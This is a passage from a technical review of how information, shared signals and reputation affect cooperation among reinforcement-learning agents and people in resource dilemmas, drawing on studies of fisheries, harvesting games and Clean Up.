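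Removing a gauge may also not be enough to hide the stock. In the fishery of Danassis and colleagues, the catch is proportional to effort multiplied by stock, so an agent that knows its own effort and catch can work out the stock. If $S_{eq}$ is 2.5 and an agent at half effort catches 0.2 units, the stock is 2 units. At the water plant, a valve draws the same amount however full the plant is, so a controller without a gauge can't learn the level from its own supply until the water runs out.

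### One agent with a coarse view

Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, studied a single agent that harvests a renewable resource. The stock *s* grows by $rs(1-s/C)$ per step, where *C* is the environment's capacity and *r* is 0.8. At each step the agent harvests nothing, 80 percent of the largest possible regrowth, or 120 percent of it. The resource can sustain only the smaller harvest indefinitely. With a capacity of 8, for example, regrowth peaks at 1.6 units, and the two harvests are 1.28 and 1.92 units. If the stock is at zero before or after a harvest, the agent gets only a tenth of the usual reward.

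Barfuss and Mann rounded the stock to between six and nine levels and tried every way of merging neighbouring levels into one observation. Nine levels have eight boundaries, and each can be kept or dropped, which gives 256 possible views, from the exact level to no information about the stock. The agent had no memory and treated each observation as the true state. For each view, they calculated how learning would proceed from 100 random starting policies.

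Most of the coarse views shortened learning by around 10 percent, but most also lowered the agent's average reward, and the coarsest did worst. A few views of intermediate coarseness raised the reward by about 1 percent. The views with the fastest learning all merged levels 0 and 1 but kept 1 and 2 separate, so the agent could still tell a nearly empty resource from a recovering one. The views with the highest rewards shared no obvious pattern, so a designer has no rule for choosing one in advance.

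The faster learning didn't come from more examples of each observation, because the equations average every update over unlimited experience. An ordinary agent has limited experience and might gain more from a coarse view, but the calculation cannot show how much.

The gain in reward is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, under which a rational decision maker never does worse with better information. A skipper with an exact sonar reading can always round it and act as a skipper with a cruder sonar would, so the exact reading can only add options. Likewise, an agent with the exact view in the harvest task could use any policy available under a coarse one, but it didn't learn the better policy. The theorem covers the best possible use of information, while Barfuss and Mann measured the result of a particular learning process.

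The agent learned to maximise its reward with a discount factor of 0.9, but Barfuss and Mann scored it on its undiscounted long-run average reward. With six stock levels, the best plan by the discounted measure would earn about 21 percent less per step than the plan with the highest average. The difference is about 2 percent with eight or nine levels, and there is none with seven. Barfuss and Mann note that the successful coarse views made the agent act as if it were more patient than it was. Raising the discount factor is a more direct way to make an agent patient.

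The comparison also used the same learning settings for every view, which may have favoured some of them. In a separate navigation task, the best settings for an agent that sensed only the walls on either side of it had more exploration and less weight on future reward than the best settings for an agent that saw its exact position. Anyone comparing views of a stock should therefore tune the settings separately for each view.

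Memory can make up for what an agent can't observe. Barfuss and Mann built another task in which an agent earns a point for each move between two positions and loses one for staying put. When its observations were pure noise and it had no memory, the agent could do no better than choose at random, which earned zero on average. Once it could remember its own last action, it learned to alternate and earned the maximum. A group that can't see the stock can also use a shared clock to take turns.

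### Two agents that cannot tell which game they face

In a further experiment, two agents played either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, with equal probability each time. In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates, and defecting is best if the other defects. Each agent got a reading of which game it was in, and Barfuss and Mann varied how often that reading was wrong, from never to half the time.

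With accurate readings, both agents learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and usually learned to cooperate in the stag hunt. A little noise lowered their rewards, because they defected whenever they mistook a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. Above a critical noise level, however, cooperating whatever the reading became stable for both agents and earned each of them 5 points on average. Mutual defection, which earned 0 points, remained stable too, so the result still depended on the starting policies. Learning also slowed greatly near the critical level, so a researcher who stopped training early could misjudge which policies the agents would eventually learn.

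Invented payoffs show where such a threshold comes from:

| What the two agents do | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 6 | 2 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | −1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the other agent always cooperates and your reading is "prisoner's dilemma". If readings are wrong with probability ν, defecting gains you 1 point with probability 1 − ν and costs you 3 points with probability ν. It stops paying when

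$$(1-\nu)\cdot 1 < \nu\cdot 3, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \nu > \tfrac14.$$

At a noise level of 20 percent, agents that follow their readings earn about 2.2 points each, compared with 2.5 when the readings are perfect. Slightly noisy readings can therefore be worse than either perfect readings or none.

When only one agent's readings were noisy, the benefit disappeared. Above a certain noise level the uninformed agent learned to cooperate all the time, while the informed one defected in every prisoner's dilemma and earned more than 5 points on average. The invented payoffs give the same pattern:

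| Who can tell the games apart | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Only the first | 5.5 | 2 |

With these payoffs, choosing whether to look is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns more by looking, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither looks. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which applies to a single decision maker whose knowledge doesn't change how anyone else behaves. Barfuss and Mann conclude that an outside authority might have to maintain this kind of uncertainty, because competing agents are unlikely to do so themselves. The designer of a water system could be that authority, but only if no controller can work out the hidden information another way, as a boat can from its catch.

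This was a matrix game with no resource stock. Each new game was drawn at random, regardless of the agents' earlier actions, so they could not deplete anything. In a fishery, agents that can't see the stock also can't see that it is about to collapse, a risk the matrix game leaves out. The result is a reason to test hiding the stock, but it doesn't show that doing so protects the stock.

Such a test would train three otherwise identical groups, one with an exact reading of the resource, one with a coarse reading and one with none, all giving the same weight to neighbours' rewards. In a fourth group, one agent should have the exact reading and the rest none. If that agent takes much more than the others, the group's restraint depends on no agent having better information than the rest.

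### What people do when the resource is uncertain

Experiments on people give little support for hiding the resource. *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2018) surveyed 33 experiments published between 1990 and 2014 and found that most kinds of uncertainty lowered what groups earned, including uncertainty about the size of the stock, its growth rate and the length of the game. The exception was uncertainty about how many people shared the resource, which led people to ask for less.

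Mantilla gives two main explanations for the usual pattern. People interpret vague information optimistically, and when they can't calculate an equal share, they follow their own inclinations, so the more selfish people take more. Neither explanation obviously applies to a valve controller, which has no social norms.

There is, however, a third reason that needs no human psychology. In the simplest game that Mantilla describes, *n* people each request an amount from a pool whose size is equally likely to be anything between α and β. If their requests add up to more than the pool holds, everyone gets nothing. At the Nash equilibrium, each person requests

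$$x = \begin{cases} \alpha/n & \text{if } \beta < \alpha(n+1)/n,\\ \beta/(n+1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the range is narrow, people share out the smallest amount the pool could hold. When it is wide, they gamble. For five people and a pool that averages 500 units, this gives:

| Pool size | Request per person | Chance that the pool covers it | Average payoff per person | Best average the group could get |
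|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 500 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 465 to 535 | 93 | 100% | 93 | 93 |
| 250 to 750 | 125 | 25% | 31 | 56 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 167 | 17% | 28 | 50 |

An agent that requests more keeps the gain but shares the added risk with everyone, as with an extra tonne of fish. Any agent that learns to maximise its own reward could make the same gamble. The algebra also suggests that a narrow range of blur makes requests smaller, while a wide one makes them larger.

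Mantilla reports that Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman ran this game with ranges 0, 500 and 1,000 units wide, and that total requests rose with the width. When they added narrower ranges in a later experiment, only 31 of 60 people followed the predicted pattern of requesting less and then more. The resource in this game doesn't regrow, but experiments with resources that do regrow had similar results. Hine and Gifford found that people harvested more when they weren't told the likely range of the growth rate or the stock. Roch and Samuelson found that people also harvested more when the range of growth rates was wider but the average was the same.

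A newer experiment bears more directly on whether to show the stock. Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell (2025), in *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty*, had 83 pairs of unpaid volunteers draw, without talking, from a pool that refilled only if the pair took no more than half of it in a round. Games lasted longer when the players knew the size of the pool. A player who knows the size can take a quarter and hope the other does too, while a player who doesn't has to guess the limit. After the first failure to refill, players who didn't know the size cut back more sharply, but their games still tended to end sooner.

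Knowing how harvests determine earnings seems to matter less than knowing the size of the stock. Apesteguia (2006), in *Does information matter in the commons*, compared people who knew how their earnings depended on everyone's harvest with people who had to learn it from the results of each round. Both groups moved towards the Nash equilibrium, and their total harvests did not differ significantly. The second group was in much the same position as a reinforcement-learning agent, which also starts without knowing the payoff function.

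Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, restricted people's view of a resource that regrew from what they left. He used the token-collecting game from the 2010 experiments, with 23 groups of five. Some groups saw the whole grid of 29 by 29 cells, and others saw only what was within six cells of their own figure. Janssen fitted a regression to the harvests, which implies roughly these totals for groups that began in each condition:

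| Condition | Tokens in the first period | Tokens in the third period |
|---|---|---|
| No chat, full view | 293 | 281 |
| No chat, limited view | 306 | 246 |
| Chat, full view | 411 | 515 |
| Chat, limited view | 416 | 456 |

The limited view did no harm at first and may have helped. In the first period, groups with a limited view collected more than the others in a direct comparison, but the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.08) and the effect was not significant in the regression. Janssen suggests that, with the limited view, people who cooperate as long as others do took longer to notice when somebody was being greedy. Over later periods the limited view became a handicap, and groups that could chat improved less than half as fast with it as without it.

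The experiment can't show how much of this came from hiding the resource, because the limited view hid both the tokens and the other players. People took isolated tokens more often when no other player was in view, which suggests that hiding what players did was part of the problem. The effect of limiting information also varies between settings. In *The Effect of Information in a Behavioral Irrigation Experiment* (Janssen, Anderies and colleagues, 2015), giving groups less information did not change their average performance. Janssen, Tyson and Lee found in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* that restricting communication affected groups more than restricting information did.

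More information can also make groups do worse. Osborne, Sundström and Bodin (2019), in *Ecological interdependencies and resource competition*, put 138 students into groups of three that managed two linked forests. One player had one forest alone, and the other two shared the second. Each player chose how many hours to harvest, and harvesting either forest too much or too little reduced what the other could yield. The researchers varied whether the players could chat and whether they saw one another's hours and harvests.

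| What the players had | Groups | Average coins per round | Average distance from the best number of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 11.9 | 3.6 |
| Information only | 12 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Chat only | 8 | 19.1 | 1.9 |
| Both | 19 | 17.5 | 2.7 |

Osborne and colleagues had expected groups with both chat and information to do best, but adding information to chat lowered earnings and slowed improvement. Groups with chat alone had improved significantly by the third round, while groups with both took until the seventh. The researchers suggest that the extra figures gave players too much to think about and encouraged them to compete. Only eight groups had chat alone, so a few unusually good ones could account for part of the difference. The figures also described the other players' conduct, not the state of the forests, which recovered fully after every round. The experiment therefore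 gives no reason to hide the level of a resource that people can deplete.

### An informed party that chooses what to reveal

A designer could let one party see the state of the resource and choose what to tell the others, instead of showing every agent the same fixed reading. Economists call the problem of choosing well *information design*. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted it to learning agents in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their signalling game, a sender sees the full state and sends a message, and then a receiver who sees less acts. The message doesn't directly affect anyone's reward, so the sender can gain only by changing what the receiver does.

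The receiver is free to ignore the message, which limits what the sender can achieve. Suppose that each message recommends an action. Let *P(s)* be the probability of state *s*, φ(*a*|*s*) the probability that the sender recommends action *a* in that state, and *w(s,a)* the receiver's payoff. The receiver has reason to follow the advice if

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(a\mid s)\,\big[w(s,a)-w(s,a')\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

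for every recommended action *a* and every alternative *a'*. These are the obedience constraints. They require each recommendation to be good for the receiver on average, although it can be bad in some of the states where the sender gives it.

In a simple example, a fishery authority knows whether each season is poor, which happens one year in three. A boat that holds back gains one tonne in a poor season, through its own later catches, and loses one tonne in a good season. A skipper who knows only the odds will fish hard every year. If the authority reports honestly, the skipper holds back one year in three. But the authority can instead recommend holding back in every poor season and just under half of the good ones. That advice is right slightly more often than it is wrong, so the skipper follows it and holds back in nearly two years out of three.

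The same formula shows that information cannot help if fishing hard gives a boat a higher reward in every state of the resource. Every bracket for the recommendation to hold back is then negative, so no choice of messages can satisfy the constraint. This was the case in the first four-boat fishery, where a boat that defected always landed one tonne more. The designer there would have to change the rewards, or make the boats' later behaviour depend on what each one did earlier.

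Training a sender and a receiver together is also difficult because the sender's first messages are random. The receiver learns to ignore them, and from then on neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Lin and colleagues made two changes to the learning algorithm to prevent this. When it updates the sender, the algorithm accounts for how the message alters the receiver's choice of action. It also penalises the sender if the receiver would have done better by responding to a different message. The messages can describe the state instead of naming an action, so one bad recommendation is less likely to destroy the receiver's trust.

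The first test used a standard example with the same numbers as the fishery authority example. A professor recommends students to an employer, one student in three is strong, and the professor wants all of them hired. Senders trained with the obedience constraints learned the mixture of truth and exaggeration that was best for the professor. Senders trained without them learned to send messages that the employer ignored. DIAL, which trains the sender on the receiver's errors, produced honest letters, the best outcome for the employer.

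In the second test, the receiver walked around a small grid looking for a green apple it could not see. The sender knew where everything was and earned a reward only when the receiver reached a red apple. Updates to the sender had to account for the receiver's response in this task. The sender earned less when the receiver could see more, so an agent that could measure the resource itself would be harder to steer.

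Lin and colleagues point out that a sender's goal could be the total reward of both parties instead of only its own. A designer could extend that goal to a whole group of harvesters. It is unclear how well this would work in a commons, because neither test had a shared stock and each had a single receiver. Lin and colleagues set out a version with several receivers but did not test it. In a fishery, whether one skipper should follow advice to hold back depends on whether the others follow theirs, so the constraints for different boats would depend on one another.

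Mantilla proposes a related experiment on people, in which one member of a group knows more precisely how much the group must contribute to avert a climate catastrophe and may mislead the others. He expects some to refuse to cooperate because they won't believe what they hear. He also describes an experiment by Joireman and colleagues in which people drawing water from a reservoir of unknown size were warned that it was almost empty. They drew less for three rounds, saw that the water had not run out, and went back to taking as much as before.

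## Giving agents a common signal for taking turns

A signal can help a group even if it carries no information about the resource. Danassis and colleagues simulated a fishery in which every boat saw the same number. The number ran through a fixed cycle, like the days of the week, and had no connection with the fish. Fleets that saw it usually caught more, and some kept alive a stock that fleets without the signal wiped out.

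### The experiment

The fleets had 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 boats. Each boat had its own small neural network, which set its effort based on the boat's last effort, the resulting catch and the common signal. The network received no information about the stock, the other boats or how many there were. Each boat's reward was its own catch.

The signal was a list of *G* entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The 1 moved one place at each step and returned to its initial position after *G* steps. *G* usually equalled the number of boats. The cycle began at a random point in each episode, so a given signal did not always appear at the same stage of the episode. Fleets without a signal received a list with a single entry, which never changed.

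Danassis and colleagues varied the size of the fishery from 20 to 120 percent of the limit of sustainable harvesting. On this scale, the limit of immediate depletion is about 63 percent. They trained the boats with PPO for up to 5,000 episodes of at most 500 steps, ran each setting eight times, and averaged the last ten episodes of each run.

### Correlated equilibrium

A traffic light shows how a signal can coordinate people without telling them anything about the road. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) gives an example with two drivers who meet at an intersection. These are the costs to each, where a negative cost is a benefit:

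| What the drivers do | Cost to you | Cost to the other driver |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | 5 | 5 |
| You go, the other stops | −1 | 1 |
| You stop, the other goes | 1 | −1 |
| Both stop | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get green. A driver who sees red knows that the other will go, so stopping costs 1 and going costs 5. A driver who sees green does best to go. Both therefore obey the light without enforcement, at an average cost of 0. Without a light, if both drivers follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is for each to go with probability 1/3. They then crash one time in nine, and the average cost is 1.

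Obeying the light is a correlated equilibrium. In general, a signal assigns an action $a_i$ to each agent *i*, and no agent should gain by switching to another action $a_i'$:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} P(a_{-i}\mid a_i)\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $u_i$ for agent *i*'s payoff. This has the same form as the obedience constraints on an informed sender, except that the agent is uncertain about what the others will do instead of about the state of the resource.

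Danassis and colleagues argue that boats without a common signal cannot rule out the possibility that they will all fish hard at the same time, because nothing links one boat's choices to another's. With a common signal, the boats can fish hard on different dates from one another or all rest on the same date.

### Catches and survival

A fishery in the table counts as lasting if its fish survived for an average of at least 475 steps. The table gives the size of the smallest fishery that lasted, as a percentage of the limit of sustainable harvesting, and the total catch in a fishery at 80 percent of that limit. The last column gives the catch from the best steady effort.

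| Boats | Smallest lasting fishery, no signal | Smallest lasting fishery, signal | Catch, no signal | Catch, signal | Catch, steady plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 176 | 199 | 209 |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 201 | 275 | 418 |
| 8 | 50% | 40% | 200 | 291 | 836 |
| 16 | 60% | 50% | 248 | 305 | 1,672 |
| 32 | 100% | 70% | 87 | 316 | 3,345 |
| 64 | 100% | 90% | 62 | 80 | 6,690 |

Danassis and colleagues report that the signal widened the range of sustainable fisheries by 46 percent on average. That matches a count for fleets of 8 or more, whose fisheries lasted up to the limit in 13 settings without the signal and 19 with it.

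They also report that the signal raised the total catch by an average of 258 percent across 44 combinations of fleet and fishery size. Four of these combinations contribute three quarters of that average, and the median gain is about 19 percent. In the most extreme case, eight boats in a fishery at 40 percent of the limit exhausted the fish after about 11 steps without the signal, landing 4.7 units. With the signal they landed 160, a rise of 3,306 percent.

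The signal also raised some fleets' catch in fisheries that lasted with or without it. The four boats in the table, for example, caught 37 percent more. But with two boats, the signal lowered the catch by 9 percent in a fishery at 50 percent of the limit and by 5 percent in one at 60 percent. Large fleets remained far from the best possible catch even when the signal helped. With sixteen boats, the catch rose from 15 to 18 percent of the steady plan's catch.

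The benefit faded as fish became plentiful. At 120 percent of the limit, the signal changed the catch by less than 2 percent in fleets of up to 16 boats. It raised the catch by 14 percent with 32 boats and 18 percent with 64. When the researchers doubled the fish's growth rate for the fleet of 64, the signal lowered the catch by 7 percent at 120 percent of the limit.

Learning speed followed a similar pattern. Fleets with the signal needed 13 percent fewer episodes on average to settle up to the limit, but 14 percent more above it. Danassis and colleagues suggest that when fish are plentiful, episodes last long enough to learn from anyway and the boats affect one another less. A fleet counted as settled only once its fish had lasted at least 475 steps in 200 consecutive episodes, with its average reward changing by no more than 5 percent. Faster settling in a scarce fishery therefore partly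 means that the fleet learned sooner to keep the fish alive.

The cycle's length did not have to match the number of boats. Danassis and colleagues gave 32 boats cycles of 16, 23, 32, 41 and 48 dates. Every cycle more than tripled the average catch, and the longest did best. The choice of algorithm mattered more, since fleets trained with deep deterministic policy gradient still did badly with the signal. The researchers suspect that PPO succeeded because it changes the policy in small steps, which makes a sudden, ruinous change less likely.

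### Turns and rest periods

In one run with four boats and four dates, at 50 percent of the limit, two boats fished on the first and third dates and the other two on the second and fourth. In sustainable runs without the signal, all four boats fished at every step, at about 40 percent effort.

The turns looked orderly but added little to the catch. Over the eight runs in this setting, fleets with the signal landed an average of 187 units and fleets without it 179, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.42). Both the catch and the regrowth depend only on the boats' combined effort, so a pair on duty at 68 percent effort lands as much as four boats that always fish at 34 percent, about 261 units. The boats on duty still have to hold back, because if they fished at full effort, the stock would dwindle and the fleet would land only about 14 units.

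In another run, two boats had a cycle of three dates. One fished on the first date, the other fished on the second, and both rested on the third. If each fished at full effort on its own date, this schedule would land about 117 units in total, close to the 131 from the steady plan. Without the rest date, they would land about 7. The schedule favours the first boat out after the rest, which finds more fish and lands about a third more than the other. In the main experiments, where the cycle had as many dates as there were boats, catches remained nearly equal with and without the signal.

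To measure how much the boats used the signal, Danassis and colleagues generated 100 random combinations of last effort and last catch, paired each with every date and sampled 100 actions from the boat's policy each time. They sorted the efforts into bins and calculated the mutual information between effort *a* and date *g*:

$$I=\sum_{a,g}p(a,g)\,\log\frac{p(a,g)}{p(a)\,p(g)}.$$

This measure is 0 for a boat that fishes the same way on every date. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.69 for a boat that fishes at full effort on half the dates and stays in port on the rest. In fleets of eight, the average was 1.01 at 40 percent of the limit, 0.67 at 80 percent and 0.10 at 120 percent, so these boats used the signal most when fish were scarce. Fleets of 64 did not follow this pattern, and their values were around 0.3 from the limit upwards.

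A fleet can use the signal to take turns without landing more. With 16 boats at 60 percent of the limit, an average of five boats were nearly idle at any step when the fleet had a signal, compared with none when it had no signal. The fleet with the signal was clearly taking turns, but it landed 158 units while the fleet without one landed 176, and the difference was not significant.

### Harvesting out of turn

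The signal does not change what any boat earns from a given combination of efforts. Within a single step, a boat always catches more by fishing harder, whatever the others do or the date is. Drivers can follow a traffic light out of self-interest because the intersection has two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other stops. A single step of fishing has only one equilibrium, with every boat at full effort, so the signal cannot guide the boats to a better one.

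When a group settles into a mix of cooperators and defectors, a calendar could at least rotate the roles. In the earlier four-boat example with two of each, every boat would average 5.5 tonnes, instead of two always landing 4 and two always landing 7. The total catch would stay the same.

Over many steps, a boat that holds back can gain from larger catches later, but not enough to make it wait its turn. If one of the four boats that fish in pairs at 68 percent effort also fishes at 40 percent on its days off, it lands about 25 percent more than before once the stock has adjusted, and the others land 16 to 24 percent less. The temptation to overfish therefore remains unless the others respond.

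The other boats would have trouble responding if one fished out of turn. A boat can work out the stock from its last effort and catch, but not after a day in port, when it catches nothing however many fish there are. Its network has no memory, so it starts its next turn knowing only the date. After that turn, it could notice the missing fish and retaliate by fishing on its own day off. Danassis and colleagues did not test whether trained boats do this. Freezing the policies of three boats and retraining the fourth would show whether they do.

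The signal therefore did not remove the dilemma. The coordination problem it might have solved is limited, because boats that all fish moderately do not need to take turns. Accidental clashes between boats also explain little of the collapse in large fleets. If 32 boats chose their efforts at random and averaged half effort, their differences would largely cancel out, and a fishery at 70 or 80 percent of the limit would survive. Trained fleets without the signal exhausted such a fishery, which suggests that the boats learned to fish greedily.

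The signal more likely changed the course of learning, perhaps partly for a reason unrelated to coordination. A boat with 32 dates can learn a different effort for each, but it practises each one only once every 32 steps. This could slow its drift towards full effort, which would also fit the higher catches with longer cycles. Training also stopped once a fleet had settled, and in scarce fisheries fleets with the signal usually settled earlier. Eight boats at 80 percent of the limit trained for about 2,060 episodes with the signal and 3,090 without it, so the boats with the signal had less time to become greedy.

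A useful control would give each boat a private clock with the same number of dates, started at a different random point in every episode, and train all fleets for the same length of time. Private clocks would slow learning just as much but would not let the boats take turns. If the catch still rose as much as it does with a shared clock, the boats would not need a common signal.

### Turn-taking without a clock

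Learning agents can be very bad at taking turns on their own. In a game from *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), 2 to 10 independent learners raced for one prize. An agent that arrived alone got the whole prize. If several arrived together, each got a small share, but if all the agents arrived together, they got nothing. The full prize returned each episode, so the agents could not exhaust it.

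Under perfect turn-taking, each of *n* agents wins once in every *n* episodes. On the researchers' main measure of this, trained agents at every group size scored below agents that moved at random, by 34 percent with two agents and 74 percent with five. Standard fairness scores were still often above 0.9, because they don't depend on the order in which agents win. Neither do the two fairness measures in the fishery study, so equal catches there are not evidence that agents took turns.

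Papadopoulos and colleagues name the lack of coordination signals as one of four likely causes of poor turn-taking, but did not test adding a clock. In one version, however, every agent could see who had won the previous episode. With two agents, this should work as well as a calendar because the last loser could go next, but the agents still took turns less than random players did. This may be because an agent that gives way is rewarded only in a later episode, whereas a boat that rests can benefit within the same episode.

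Agents can also use time as a signal. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, tested 150 people and several AI models on a card game in which two partners must play their hidden cards in ascending order without communicating. A long wait suggests that a player's lowest card is high. The strongest models matched or beat people's success rate but adapted less to their partner's timing. The partners share one goal, so neither has an incentive to play out of turn.

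In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, players are tempted to leave the cleaning to others. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found that both people and trained agents took turns more when other players could identify them.

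## Letting agents see who harvested what

A shared calendar can coordinate turns, but it leaves no record of who fished out of turn. If every skipper can also see what each boat has landed, the others can respond to a particular offender. Learning agents have used such records in four ways:

| Response | What an agent must observe | How the observation affects the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | what another agent did recently and whether it helped or harmed others | it earns reward for behaving as well or as badly in return |
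| Reputation | the conduct of agents it can tell apart, or other agents' opinions of them | its reward depends on what others think of it, and it can treat agents with bad reputations differently |
| Comparison | what the others earned or contributed | it loses reward when it is ahead of the others or behind them |
| Punishment | who offended and where that agent is now | it can pay a cost to fine or remove the offender |

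In most of these experiments, the researchers also gave some agents an extra reward that depended on what they saw, so it is often unclear whether the information or the added reward changed their behaviour.

### Clean Up with and without anonymity

The best comparison between people and agents comes from Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, where cooperating means maintaining a public good. Picking an apple does not slow regrowth, so the game does not test restraint in harvesting.

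In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had 120 people play in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which players could identify one another and seven in which they could not, and half the groups started with each version. In the identifiable version, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had cleaned recently. In the anonymous version, the other players all looked alike and people saw only their own bar. The researchers also trained 120 agents for each version and tested them in groups of five. The later paper *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* reports the same experiment, so it is not a replication.

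| Average per group and episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

People played longer episodes with faster regrowth, so their totals are not comparable with those of the agents.

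The 2025 paper concludes that anonymity destroys cooperation, but on average anonymous people still cleaned 85 percent as much as identifiable people and earned 80 percent as many points. One likely reason is that a little cleaning benefits the person who does it. When nobody else in the group did much cleaning, a person who did collected about 150 apples, while people in groups without any cleaners collected about 110 each. Free-riding became tempting when the other four all cleaned, because a free rider then collected about 466 apples, compared with 372 for each person in a group where everyone cleaned.

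The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate perfectly. A random order would score about 0.59. The agents clearly took turns when they were identifiable, but the people's order was close to random in both versions.

People brought their own concern for reputation to the game. On a seven-point scale, they rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 on average when identifiable and 1.8 when anonymous. The agents had no such concern until the researchers built one into their reward:

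$$r = r_{\text{game}} - a\,\max(\bar c - c,\,0) - b\,\max(c - \bar c,\,0).$$

Here *c* is the agent's recent cleaning and $\bar c$ is the group's average. Each step of cleaning adds 1 to *c*, and *c* shrinks by 3 percent per step. The weight *a* averaged about 2.7 and *b* about 0.18. An agent one unit below the average therefore lost about 2.7 points at every step, more than it would gain from two apples, while an agent one unit above lost only about 0.18.

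The formula rewards matching the others. A group in which nobody cleans receives no penalty, but once some agents start cleaning, the rest have a strong reason to follow. The formula uses only the group's average, so an agent could work out its penalty without knowing who had cleaned.

Anonymity made that average less accurate. The 2021 paper describes a version in which agents counted only the cleaning done by others within nine squares, while the 2025 paper describes adding noise to the figures. In both descriptions, the change affected the reward as well as what the agents saw, so the results do not show what would happen if a designer hid identities without changing the reward.

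By the end of training, the agents lost little reward to the penalty. The 2025 paper takes this as a sign that the penalty mainly helped them discover cleaning. But they may have lost little because the penalty still deterred them, just as a fine can deter people who never have to pay it. Removing the penalty after training and letting the agents continue to learn would show whether they still needed it.

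### Envy, guilt and imitation

In the apple game, cooperation does mean restraint. Hughes and colleagues used a version with five agents and a beam that imposed fines instead of time-outs. A fine cost the agent that fired 1 point and its target 50. At every step, each agent could see a running total of what every player had earned recently, in which older rewards gradually faded. If $e_i$ is that total for agent *i*, its reward became

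$$u_i = r_i - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0) - \frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0).$$

The first penalty works like envy, lowering an agent's reward when others earn more than it does, and the second works like guilt, lowering the reward when the agent earns more than others.

Envy gives an agent a reason to police the others. With *a* at 5, one of the values that worked best, an agent ten points behind one rival and level with the other three loses 12.5 points per step. If it fines that rival, the loss falls to 3.75 points, because the agent is now behind only the other three, by one point each. Over-harvesters pull ahead while they are stripping a patch, so the others fine them at about the right time.

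One envious agent out of five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, although the group lost much of its gain to fines. Guilt helped only a little in the apple game, even when all five agents had it. It worked well in Clean Up because an agent that was ahead could help the others catch up by cleaning. But most of the group had to feel guilt, since selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. Both penalties lost their benefit when Hughes and colleagues delayed them, so a fishery that published catches only at the end of the season might not get the same effect.

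In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) built reciprocity differently, by training one selfish agent with four imitators. The imitators were rewarded for their own apples but lost reward when their conduct differed from the selfish agent's. In one version, the researchers measured conduct by counting the apples near each one an agent picked, to a maximum of three. If the selfish agent took isolated apples, the imitators had a reason to do the same, and everyone's harvest suffered.

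In a second version, the imitators learned for themselves which actions helped or harmed them, which required access to everything the selfish agent observed and did. The method also assumes that all agents have the same abilities and rewards, so it would not suit a river where some users are upstream of others.

In both versions, the groups began to deplete the apples early in training and then recovered. Groups of selfish agents did not recover, and on average they picked their apples only a tenth of the way through an episode.

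The selfish agent had no built-in concern for the others, so its restraint depended on the imitators, whose reciprocity made restraint its best response. Eccles and colleagues tested this in Clean Up. They took a selfish agent that had learned to clean, put several copies of it together without imitators, and continued training them. The copies soon cleaned less, and the group's reward fell.

### Gossip about who over-harvested

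An agent that sees only its surroundings will miss most of what happens elsewhere. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva let ten DQN agents in the apple game pass on their opinions of one another. At each step, the simulation worked as follows:

1. Each agent looked at the area within five squares of itself and judged the conduct of the agents it could see there.
2. It blended each judgement, −1 for bad conduct or +1 for good, into its existing opinion of that agent.
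3. It averaged its opinions with those of every agent within a set distance. The distance was zero in one version, five squares in another and unlimited in a third.
4. The program averaged the whole group's opinions of each agent, smoothed the result over recent observations and added it to that agent's reward.

In the local version, the communication network changed constantly as the agents moved around. Each agent also saw the others in red if it rated them badly and in yellow otherwise.

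Wu and Silva wrote the rules for judging conduct in advance, so the agents did not have to work out which conduct preserved the apples. An agent got a bad mark for eating one of the last two apples in an observer's view and a good mark for standing next to such an apple without taking it. If an observer saw no apples, it gave every agent in view a bad mark. Firing the time-out beam at an agent in good standing also earned a bad mark, but firing at one with a negative reputation did not change the shooter's reputation.

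At every distance Wu and Silva used, each agent harvested more than 110 apples per episode with reputation, compared with about 50 without it. Wider gossip made the harvest larger and more sustainable, although groups with unlimited gossip improved more slowly at first and moved ahead only after about 5,000 episodes. Without gossip, sustainability varied greatly between the ten training runs.

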